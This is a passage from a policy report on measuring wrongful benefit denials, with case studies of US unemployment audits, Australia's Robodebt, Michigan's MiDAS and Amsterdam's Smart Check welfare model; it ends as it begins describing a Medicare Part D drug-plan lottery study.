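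Each week, every state draws a random sample of that week's denials. It must collect 150 cases a year for each of three grounds for denial: the worker earned too little to qualify, left the last job for a reason that rules out benefits, or failed a continuing condition such as being available for work. Trained investigators then contact workers, employers and third parties, obtain missing information and decide the issue again.

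*Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023), by the National Employment Law Project (NELP), gives the national error rates for 2020. NELP campaigns for workers' rights, but the figures come from the government. The last two columns show how the 2024 investigations went.

| Ground for refusal | Improper denials, 2020 | Cases completed, 2024 | Completed without a claimant interview, 2024 |
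|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings too low | 17.7% | 7,745 | 55.7% |
| Reason for leaving the job | 10.3% | 7,710 | 50.1% |
| Continuing conditions | 13.1% | 7,694 | 41.2% |

State rates of improper denial ranged from 1% or less to 45%, the highest being for earnings denials in New Mexico. From 2013 to 2023, between 9% and 19% of all denials were improper, according to NELP's *Workers Denied*. Causes include states misapplying the law, employers sending incomplete wage records and workers misunderstanding questions on the form.

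The method's main weakness is that some claimants are never interviewed. Wage records can often settle whether someone earned enough without an interview. But if the question is whether a worker quit or was fired, and the worker never answers, the investigator has only the file and the employer's account. The denial was often based on those same sources, so the published rate of wrongful denials for these cases is probably too low.

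By contrast, the definition of an improper denial raises the rate. Investigators examine only the ground on which the state refused the claim. If a state refuses a worker for quitting and the investigator finds that the employer laid the worker off, the denial counts as improper, even if the worker could not have collected benefits anyway because of a long trip abroad. It also counts if the deadline for changing the decision has passed. The rate therefore measures wrong decisions, as a test of a gatekeeper should, but overstates how many people were owed money.

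The department also calculates an adjusted rate, which leaves out improper denials that the state was already correcting or that a worker's appeal had reversed. Comparing the two rates shows the share of mistakes that the system catches without the audit. The arithmetic for systems A and B had to use an assumed value for this share.

States collect these figures even when they aren't testing anything, so a state that installs new software already has a baseline. With 150 cases a year, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of wrongful denials on one ground, from 13% to 26%. It would usually miss a smaller rise unless it sampled more cases, which the rules allow.

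The program's headline numbers leave out workers who were wrongly refused all benefits, because the numbers come from a sample of payments and those workers received none. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts overpayments for 2025 at 12.65% of benefits, or $4.6 billion, and underpayments at 0.50%, or $179 million. On those figures, errors in workers' favor cost 25 times as much as errors against them.

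### Food assistance and disability benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people with low incomes buy food, splits its reviews in a similar way. States re-examine a sample of households that receive benefits to measure the payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments. They re-examine a separate sample of households whose benefits they refused, suspended or ended to measure the case and procedural error rate.

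As its name implies, the second rate mixes two kinds of mistake. A reviewer marks a case as an error if the state refused an eligible household, or if it rightly refused a household but sent a defective notice or broke another procedural rule. If 10 of 100 refusals were wrong and another 25 were right but came with a faulty notice, the error rate would be 35%, although the rate of wrongful denials would be 10%. Faulty notices matter too, but a pilot that copied this measure would need to report the two parts separately. Reviewers also work mainly from the case record, so they can miss an eligible household whose record doesn't prove its eligibility.

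Congress has attached financial consequences only to the payment error rate. States with high rates face penalties, and a 2025 law also tied a state's share of benefit costs to this rate. A state can lower its payment error rate by refusing doubtful applications, because refused households are not in the sample of recipients. Its case and procedural error rate might rise as a result, but the state would face no financial penalty for that.

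State agencies make the first decisions on Social Security disability claims on behalf of the federal government. The Social Security Act requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the states' approvals before payments begin and, as far as feasible, to pick those most likely to be wrong. It sets no quota for reviewing denials. The agency draws random samples of both approvals and denials to measure the states' accuracy, but it judges them on the evidence in the file.

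There is a reasonable case for reviewing approvals more than denials, because a refused applicant can appeal but nobody appeals an approval, so many wrongful approvals would last for years without a review. But an examiner who knows that a reviewer will probably reopen an approval, and probably won't reopen a denial, has a reason to refuse borderline cases. Appeals are supposed to balance this, but they depend on sick people pursuing them. The reviewers also pick the approvals most likely to be wrong, so the error rate they find doesn't apply to approvals in general, whereas even a small random sample of denials can give an unbiased estimate of the error rate among all denials.

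### What a second decision can get wrong

A re-review is another person's judgment, which can also be wrong, as the split among Humana's reviewers suggests. Such errors don't cancel out when wrongful denials are the minority, because reviewers have more correct denials to misjudge. Suppose reviewers catch every wrongful denial but also mistake 5% of the correct ones for errors. If they report a rate of 13.3%, the true rate is only 8.7%. If they instead make no false alarms but miss one wrongful denial in five, a reported rate of 13.3% means a true rate of 16.6%.

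The Inspector General's method is closer to the second pattern. A physician who thought a service was necessary had to convince a panel, but one who thought it was unnecessary could normally close the case alone. The panel filtered out mistaken findings that a service was necessary, while mistaken findings that it was unnecessary got less scrutiny. This makes the 13% more persuasive as a minimum but less useful as a central estimate.

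In unemployment insurance, auditors and appeals bodies sometimes reach opposite conclusions about the same worker. If auditors find a denial improper and an appeals body later rules against the worker, the denial still counts as improper as long as the auditors stand by their finding. The statistic requires some rule for resolving these disagreements, but the choice of rule affects the reported rate of improper denials.

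Programs differ more in how they handle missing documents. The Inspector General's reviewers worked from what the insurers supplied, though they asked for records that seemed to be missing. If a doctor never sent the scan that would have proved the need for surgery, the reviewers would have upheld the denial. An unemployment investigator who lacks evidence phones the employer. The health audit's 13% and the unemployment program's 10% to 18% are therefore not comparable, and a payer could make its gatekeeper look better by reviewing only the file. The choice of method matters most where many first refusals are due to paperwork problems, as in the ambulance pilot.

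Unemployment investigators judge sampled denials by the state's own law and written policy, so a state that raises its earnings threshold can refuse thousands more workers without raising its improper denial rate. The program also excludes claims that workers withdrew, and it cannot include workers who gave up on a confusing form.

The auditors also don't find out what happened to people after the denials. The Inspector General couldn't estimate what the wrongful denials had cost patients because too many files had no cost data, and the Labor Department does not follow workers after the week it samples. In its statistics, an improper denial counts the same whether the worker started a new job the next morning or lost an apartment.

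## Australia's Robodebt, expanded before anyone counted the wrong debts

American unemployment auditors phone the employer when pay records are missing. In July 2015 Australia's welfare agency largely stopped doing this for people it suspected it had overpaid. It asked them to explain the discrepancy themselves, and if they didn't, it estimated their past income from annual tax data and demanded money back. Australians call the scheme Robodebt. By the time the government abandoned the method in late 2019, the agency had raised 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people, according to the University of Sydney (2023).

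Robodebt used data matching and simple arithmetic, not AI. Unlike prior authorization, it took back money that the agency had already paid. But making someone repay a benefit they were entitled to has the same effect as refusing it, only years later, so this report treats such a debt as a wrongful denial.

### How averaging creates a debt

The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid unemployment and student benefits through a program called Centrelink. Under Australian law, the benefit for each fortnight depends on the person's earnings in that fortnight. The tax office usually has only an annual earnings total from each employer, with the dates of employment.

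Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income while on benefits, so she owes nothing. The software compares the A$13,000 in her tax record with the zero she reported to Centrelink and flags a discrepancy. If the employment dates her employer reported cover the whole financial year, the software divides A$13,000 by 26 fortnights and assigns A$500 to each one, including the 13 in which she had no job.

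Suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, a simplified version of the real income test. The software would then calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing her debt to A$2,860.

She would have had no debt if her employer had given accurate dates, because the software would have assigned all her earnings to the fortnights she worked. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, so a student who worked two weeks in each holiday could appear in the tax data as having had one continuous job.

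Averaging can also make a debt too small. Suppose a man claims benefits all year, earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and reports none of it. Under the same simplified test, Centrelink overpaid him by A$450 in each of those fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. Averaging assigns him A$500 in all 26 fortnights and produces a debt of A$5,200. So whether the scheme charged too much overall depended on how many people were like the woman and how many were like the man. DHS could have found out by comparing a sample of debts with real pay records.

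The department already knew that averaging was unreliable. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, reports that DHS had matched tax data against benefit records for years and found about 300,000 discrepancies annually. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk and got payroll records from employers where necessary. Glenn also reports that the department's guidelines allowed averaging only after staff had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income, and warned that it would give a wrong result for some people who had worked only part of the year.

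### From the 2015 budget to full rollout

The most complete history comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of the overview chapter of the commission's report.

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 left out averaging and said that the scheme needed no new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a DHS manager had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

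In its May 2015 budget, the government forecast that a package of welfare compliance measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the new matching scheme. DHS planned 866,857 reviews covering the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13 and expected them to save A$1.1 billion before costs, or about A$1,270 per review.

The Royal Commission identified two weaknesses in this forecast. A discrepancy doesn't always mean Centrelink overpaid someone, as the woman's case shows. Staff had also already investigated the 20,000 riskiest files from each year, and those files had probably yielded most of the money.

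| Date | Step | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pilot in two stages, with staff handling the cases | 2,600 people |
| March 2015 | Cabinet committee approves the scheme | |
| July 2015 | Staff begin applying the new method by hand | 100,000 cases |
| December 2015 | Government adds two more financial years | |
| July 2016 | Limited release of the online system | About 1,000 people |
| September 2016 | Full rollout | 20,000 letters a week |

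Glenn's report says that DHS ran the pilot before seeking government approval. But the pilot's final report is dated August 25, 2015, five months after the cabinet committee approved the scheme and almost eight weeks after staff began working through the 100,000 cases. Managers may have seen some results earlier, but neither decision could have relied on the finished report.

The Royal Commission found that DHS launched the full online system without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual program. The software still had known faults that sometimes deleted income people had already declared and could count one job twice if the employer's name appeared differently in the two databases. DHS nevertheless estimated it would carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, 39 times the number its staff used to complete in a year.

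### What the trials measured

The 2015 pilot tested how to run the process. In the first stage, staff at one site calculated the possible debt before speaking to the person, while staff at another did so during the call. The second stage tested the use of call center staff to calculate debts for people in several risk categories. DHS also wanted to know how people responded to a new letter and whether they would accept the tax office's figures. Glenn lists the main results:

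- 69.6% of reviews ended in a debt.
- The average debt was A$2,546.
- 40% of people contacted DHS after the first letter.
- Half of those who made contact went ahead with the tax data.
- About 2% of people appealed, which was below the usual rate.

Together, the first two results mean that each review produced about A$1,770 in debts, 40% more than the budget forecast required. An official who judged the pilot by money would have considered it a success, even though that amount includes wrong debts and counts what DHS billed rather than what it collected.

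The pilot's response rates should have prompted a check on the debts. If 60% of people made no contact and another 20% accepted the tax data, DHS had no pay details from the person in up to 80% of cases. Similarly, 76% of the people the full system had processed by January 27, 2017, or 99,404, had debts based on averaging. The pilot had given a good indication of how often DHS would rely on averaging, but not of how often the resulting debts would be wrong.

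The low appeal rate offered little reassurance because most people had never responded at all. Of the 45 who appealed, nine withdrew. By the time DHS wrote its report, reviewers had decided eight of the remaining cases, changing the debt in five and setting it aside in two. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, and eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the results were a good reason to examine some debts that nobody had appealed.

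The pilot and the manual phase also differed from the system that followed. Everyone who responded during the manual phase spoke to a compliance officer, who could ask about gaps in employment, but the online system removed most of these conversations. Glenn adds that the 100,000 manual cases generally had a higher risk of overpayment than the cases left for the online system, which probably included more people who owed nothing. Even a careful error count from the manual phase would therefore probably have underestimated the error rate of the full rollout.

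DHS could have checked the pilot's debts for errors with little extra work. It still had the legal power to demand payroll records from employers. If staff had drawn 400 debts at random from the pilot and obtained the records, they could have estimated the share of wrong debts to within about 5 percentage points. That would have added about 2% to the files they already investigated each year, though some employers would have closed or lost their records.

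### The Ombudsman's question

By December 2016 newspapers were running many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of the debt from a debt collector. There were also reports of a young man's suicide. DHS paused the system in January 2017 to make changes while Glenn investigated.

Glenn asked DHS whether it had modeled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and DHS replied that it had not. He concluded that without such modeling the department "cannot say how many debts may be under-calculated or over-calculated," or by how much.

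The report, published in April 2017, advised DHS to test "a sizeable sample of debts," including those of people who had never replied to the first letter. It also recommended "a comprehensive evaluation" of the online system "in its current form" before any further expansion. After that, DHS should expand the system only in stages and consider how to reduce the risk of recovering too much. The proposed sample would have resembled the checks that US states routinely make on refused unemployment claims.

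Glenn's office also investigated individual complaints. In these six, staff recalculated the debt after the person had provided more information or asked for a reassessment:

| Person | Original debt (A$) | Debt after reassessment (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. H | 5,874.53 | 0 |
| Ms. C | 4,386.09 | 507.55 |
| Mr. S | 3,777.43 | 0 |
| Ms. G | 2,914.20 | 610.07 |
| Ms. D | 2,203.24 | 332.21 |
| Ms. B | 1,441.64 | 267.51 |

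These debts fell by 92% in total. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain, so the average error across the scheme was probably smaller, but the cases show how large an error could be and what it took to correct one. Ms. H had left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there all year. Mr. S, a casual security guard, had confirmed his annual income online because the total was correct, without realizing that the software would spread it over fortnights when he hadn't worked.

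The same report gave the government a defense, because Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" when it made its decision. A reviewer who reads only the original file would judge the debts in a similar way. By that standard, the debt of the woman in the example would also be accurate, because her file would not show when she stopped working.

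Glenn also addressed a widely reported claim that 20% of the debts were errors. That figure is the share of people who received a letter, explained the discrepancy and ended up with no debt, which, as Glenn rightly says, is not an error rate. Glenn found it reassuring that the share had been similar under the old manual process, at 17% to 25.5%.

But the comparison shows little about the remaining debts. Under the old process, an officer normally sought pay records before raising a debt, whereas the new system could raise one if the person didn't reply. The online system also handled lower-risk discrepancies, so a larger share of people should have turned out to owe nothing. If the share was still about 20%, that may be because many of the others owed nothing but had failed to prove it.

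The Royal Commission found that ministers and officials later cited Glenn's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman's office had doubts about the law but left them out of the report. Officials had given the office a favorable legal opinion from 2017 and a false explanation of why the unfavorable advice from 2014 no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior official at the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found too little admissible evidence to refer either that official or the DHS manager for prosecution.

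The scheme then continued on a much larger scale. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government notes that most people were targeted after early 2017 and cites 681,292 reviews under the revised version. The government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme but never took delivery of the firm's critical report.

### Why successful appeals did not stop it

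Some recipients appealed their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, which cast doubt on every other debt based on averaging alone.

DHS followed each ruling by looking for other evidence of that person's income, but kept using averaging for everyone else. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, and the Royal Commission found that it should at least have referred the rulings to the Department of Social Services to decide whether to appeal. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them.

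In 2018 a law firm hired by the Department of Social Services advised in a draft that averaging tax data was not a permissible way to decide entitlement. The department neither had the draft finalized nor acted on it. When a recipient named Masterton took DHS to the Federal Court in 2019, DHS recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging.

The government changed course only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. In November 2019 it said it would no longer raise debts from averaged data alone, and it settled a second case, in which the court declared one such debt invalid.

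### What the scheme saved and what it cost

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It then settled a class action, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The payments covered interest on the money the government had taken, not distress.

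The claimants appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced a second settlement in 2025, calling the scheme "illegal and immoral" (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). The court approved the settlement on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

| Item | Amount |
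|---|---|
| Forecast savings from the 2015 package, over five years | A$1.7 billion |
| Total value of the debts the government wiped out | A$1.751 billion |
| Refunds, to about 381,000 people | A$746 million |
| First settlement, including legal costs | A$112 million |
| Second settlement: compensation | A$475 million |
| Second settlement: legal costs | A$13.5 million |
| Second settlement: administration | Up to A$60 million |

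About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, so the compensation averages A$3,800 each before any deductions for the company that funded the case. Some payments were due to begin in October 2026, but people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

Estimates of the total cost differ because they include different things. Eureka Street gives the Royal Commission's figure of A$565.2 million, a net cost that predates the second settlement. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the agencies' costs at A$971 million. If both figures come from the same accounts, the scheme brought in or saved about A$406 million, roughly a quarter of the forecast for the whole package. Adding the second settlement would raise the net cost to about A$1.1 billion.

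The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The canceled debts and both settlements add up to about that much, which is probably where the figure comes from. It overstates the loss to the budget, because the canceled debts include money the government never collected and, in many cases, was never owed. None of these totals includes what recipients and their families went through, except as far as the second settlement compensates them.

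The number of wrong debts is still unknown. The government raised unlawful debts against 526,000 people, but some of them really had been overpaid. It canceled the debts because it had no lawful proof of them, so it didn't have to establish who owed what. Counting the unlawful debts required a legal judgment about the method and a list of the cases that used it, but finding how many people owed nothing, or less than DHS demanded, would have required their actual fortnightly earnings. DHS could calculate its savings without doing either count.

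The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations. Two would require officials to document the assumptions behind savings forecasts for compliance measures and give them to the finance department, which could then test them. Under others, agencies would publish the rules that automated systems follow, and the government would consider creating a body with the power to audit such systems. None would specifically require an agency to re-decide a random sample of cases before it expands a scheme. An auditor with the proposed powers could do that, but it could also check only whether the software applied its rules correctly, which Robodebt's software often did.

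### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan counted its errors after a similar failure. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which compared workers' claims with employers' records and could accuse people of fraud without human review. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period in which the person had worked only part of the time. The agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and the software could treat a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding.

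Michigan then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect. The balance of the fund that received the penalties rose from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016, which made the system a great success by the savings criterion.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, under pressure from a lawsuit. It then re-examined about 22,000 of them and found about 93% were wrong. It refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

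The agency could calculate the fund's balance just by adding up payments, but to count the errors, staff had to reopen each case and decide whether the evidence showed that the person had knowingly misled the agency. They reviewed a whole category of cases, not only appeals. The 93% refers only to fraud. Some of these people may have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, and they would then have owed the overpayment but not the penalty.

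The penalty let the agency demand far more money for a wrong fraud finding than for a correct finding of an honest mistake. If someone had received $1,000 too much by accident, the agency could reclaim $1,000, but if the software called it fraud, the bill could reach $5,000. A state that judged the software by the money it demanded would have rated such an error up to five times better than the correct finding.

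## Amsterdam's Smart Check, a welfare pilot the city stopped

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a machine-learning model that flagged benefit applications likely to contain errors or fraud. It chose whom the city would investigate but could not refuse anyone a benefit. The city ended the test in November 2023, after the model had scored nearly 1,600 applications. Australia's Robodebt, by contrast, billed hundreds of thousands of people before the government gave it up.

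The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, because anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. Trouw, a Dutch newspaper, investigated the project with *MIT Technology Review* and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the reporters' tests on the real data and sent back totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

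### From application to decision

The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register lists the algorithms its agencies use. According to *Researchworthiness*, the register's entry for Smart Check, the model labeled every application as worth investigating or not. If it flagged one, an enforcement employee checked whether the case deserved an investigation. If so, a second employee investigated and gave advice, and a third, in the income department, made the decision. Unflagged applications went straight to the income department, whose staff could still refer them for investigation.

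An investigation burdens applicants even when it finds nothing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the joint investigation, reports that officials can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced, and that payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people." A wrong flag therefore harms the applicant, but it is a different error from a wrongful denial.

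### How the city built the model

Data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs that included an applicant's income, assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score. The city investigated applications that scored above 0.56.

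Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data. City staff had labeled more than half of the past cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgment, so if caseworkers had been harder on one group, the model could learn to be harder on it too.

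### The search for a fair model

Before launch, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was close to shadow mode, which means running a system on real cases without letting its decisions take effect. Neither Australia nor Michigan took this precaution.

The test showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

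Whether such a gap counts as bias depends on the measure. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model, with a last row calculated from the others:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
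| Missed, as a share of those worth investigating | 56% | 41% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the third row, and harder on everyone else by those in the second and fourth. The city chose the measure in the second row as its test of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To close the gap, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Suppose that 200 of 500 past investigations of Westerners had found something, against 300 of 500 for non-Westerners. Counting each successful Western case 1.25 times and each successful non-Western case 0.83 times brings both groups to 250. Swapping the weights for the unsuccessful cases brings those to 250 per group as well, so nationality no longer predicts the result in the weighted data. Reweighting removes the pattern but doesn't show whether it came from applicants' behavior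 or from caseworkers' prejudice.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the gap in the third row grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Unless its predictions are perfect, a model can't equalize all of these measures at once when the groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation.

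Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

### What the recipients' council objected to

The city had presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, members objected that inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city was processing a lot of personal data to find a few irregularities, and that it was using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control. They said about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

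Officials removed age and some other inputs but went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" about benefits. But the council's distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarizes a study in which people who did not receive benefits systematically overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, and offering a right to appeal raised that trust only slightly.

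Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model with balanced results for migrants overall could still treat migrant women unfairly. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

### The live pilot

The sources give different dates for the pilot. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August 2023, the Algorithm Register April to July, and openresearch.amsterdam April to August. The city's two main criteria, set in advance, were whether the model could assess applicants without bias and whether it could detect problem applications better than caseworkers.

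It met neither, according to the joint investigation. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although the city wanted fewer investigations, and the share of flags that proved justified barely changed. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. In the pre-launch test, the first model had wrongly flagged men more often than women, and non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch nationals.

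According to a more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about false positives conflicts with the joint investigation, because more flags with the same accuracy mean more people wrongly flagged. The city may have counted only the cases that survived the first check by enforcement staff. The journalists' version is better documented because it rests on published totals that the city produced, though officials could not exactly reproduce some of their earlier results.

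The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the model flagged 10% of the 1,600 applications, half of them wrongly, and half of the applicants were women. If it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, that would mean 44 women and 36 men. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time. The city would have needed about 15,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting such a gap. De Koning wanted roughly another 12 months of testing, which would have added only about 4,000 to 6,000 at the pilot's pace.

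Accounts also differ on the comparison with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both may be partly right, because income staff still handled every application the model didn't flag and could refer it. But caseworkers who see only the applications the model let through are not choosing independently of it. In a fair comparison, caseworkers would have sorted all 1,600 applications without seeing the model's labels.

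### Why past data gave a better result

The model was trained on people caseworkers already suspected, but in the pilot it scored everyone. Suppose a model catches half of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags a third of the rest, roughly as the first version did. Among 1,000 past investigations, half of them justified, it would flag about 417, and about 60% of those flags would be correct. Among 1,000 ordinary applications, 70 of them worth investigating, it would flag about 345, and only about 10% of those flags would be correct.

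The pilot did not go that badly, probably because many ordinary applicants are very different from the people caseworkers used to investigate and so received low scores. But Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for the pilot's applicants, which would explain the extra investigations, and that the city could easily have raised the threshold.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality. If nationality was less closely linked to errors among ordinary applicants than among those caseworkers had singled out, a correction sized for the singled-out group would be too large for ordinary applicants. This would not directly explain the reversal for sex, which the city did not try to correct. The gap between men and women may have been small all along and changed direction by chance.

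The pre-launch test also gave better evidence about the first model than about the second, reweighted one. Experts had re-investigated the applications that the first model flagged, but reweighting changed which applications scored above the threshold. Unless the city also investigated the newly flagged applications, it had no results for them. This is another case of the selective labels problem, even though the city designed the test with unusual care.

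### Which errors the pilot could see

| Error | Could the pilot detect it? |
|---|---|
| The city investigates someone whose application was sound | Yes, if the investigator recognizes that it was sound |
| The model passes over an application that breaks the rules | Only if income staff notice and refer it |
| The city investigates an eligible person and wrongly refuses the benefit | No |
| Income staff wrongly refuse someone whom the model did not flag | No, unless a colleague reviewing the decision catches it |
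| An eligible person gives up during an investigation | No |

The third row matters most here because the city wanted a higher share of investigated applications to end in rejection, so a wrongful refusal would have counted toward the model's goal. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbor who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She won in court. If the office had scored its investigations by whether they led to a cut, hers would have counted as a success until the judge ruled. The 3,400 examples used to train the model may also have included wrongful decisions like this one.

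The enforcement staff in the pilot knew the model had flagged the applications they were reviewing, which might have made them look harder for faults. The city wrote instructions and trained staff to counter this. It could have measured the effect by mixing in unflagged applications without telling staff which were which.

The same step would have shown what the model was missing. The pilot yielded little information about the applications it did not flag, beyond the ones income staff happened to refer. Investigating a random sample of them would have subjected people to bank checks and home visits just to produce a statistic, which is a serious objection in a project meant to reduce such visits. Rereading the files without contacting anyone would have been less intrusive but would have found fewer errors. This objection mostly doesn't apply to refusals, because a second look could only have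 helped the people refused.

### Why the city stopped

Early in November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that it had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that revealed "enormous bias." The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after tax officials, using an algorithm to create risk profiles, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city council backed the alderman's decision in April 2024.

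The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. If the forecast savings of €2.4 million a year had been right, they would have covered that cost in about three months. A city that judged the pilot by that forecast would have had a strong reason to continue.

No pilot could have given the city certainty about bias, and caseworkers could not meet that standard either. In a letter sent about six weeks before the pilot ended, the city's executive agreed with its auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). It also accepted their advice to discuss with the council how much certainty to seek. The model's failure to reduce investigations was a firmer reason to stop, because it did not depend on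 proving discrimination.

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, a process the city had found in its own analysis to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

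## Random assignment as a test of gatekeeping

Amsterdam could not tell how its model compared with its caseworkers, partly because it had not set aside applications for caseworkers alone to sort. A lottery creates such a comparison group, because the people who face the new gatekeeper and those who don't will be alike on average.

The best evidence of this kind on prior authorization comes from a lottery that Medicare uses to place low-income patients in drug plans. The prior authorization process involved no AI, and doctors mostly sent their requests to the plans by fax.

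### The drug plan lottery

Medicare's Part D program covers prescription drugs through private plans. About 30% of people in Medicare receive a low-income subsidy, which reduces what they pay for a covered drug to a few dollars or nothing. If they don't choose a plan, Medicare randomly assigns them to one in their region whose premium the subsidy fully covers. It randomly assigns them again if that plan leaves the market or raises its premium above the subsidy.

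For these patients, the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover and which they restrict. New York's random assignment included nine plans in 2009. Six covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those required prior authorization.

Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, studied people whom Medicare had reassigned in this way. For each drug, region and year, they compared people whose assigned plan required authorization for the drug with people whose assigned plan covered it without authorization.

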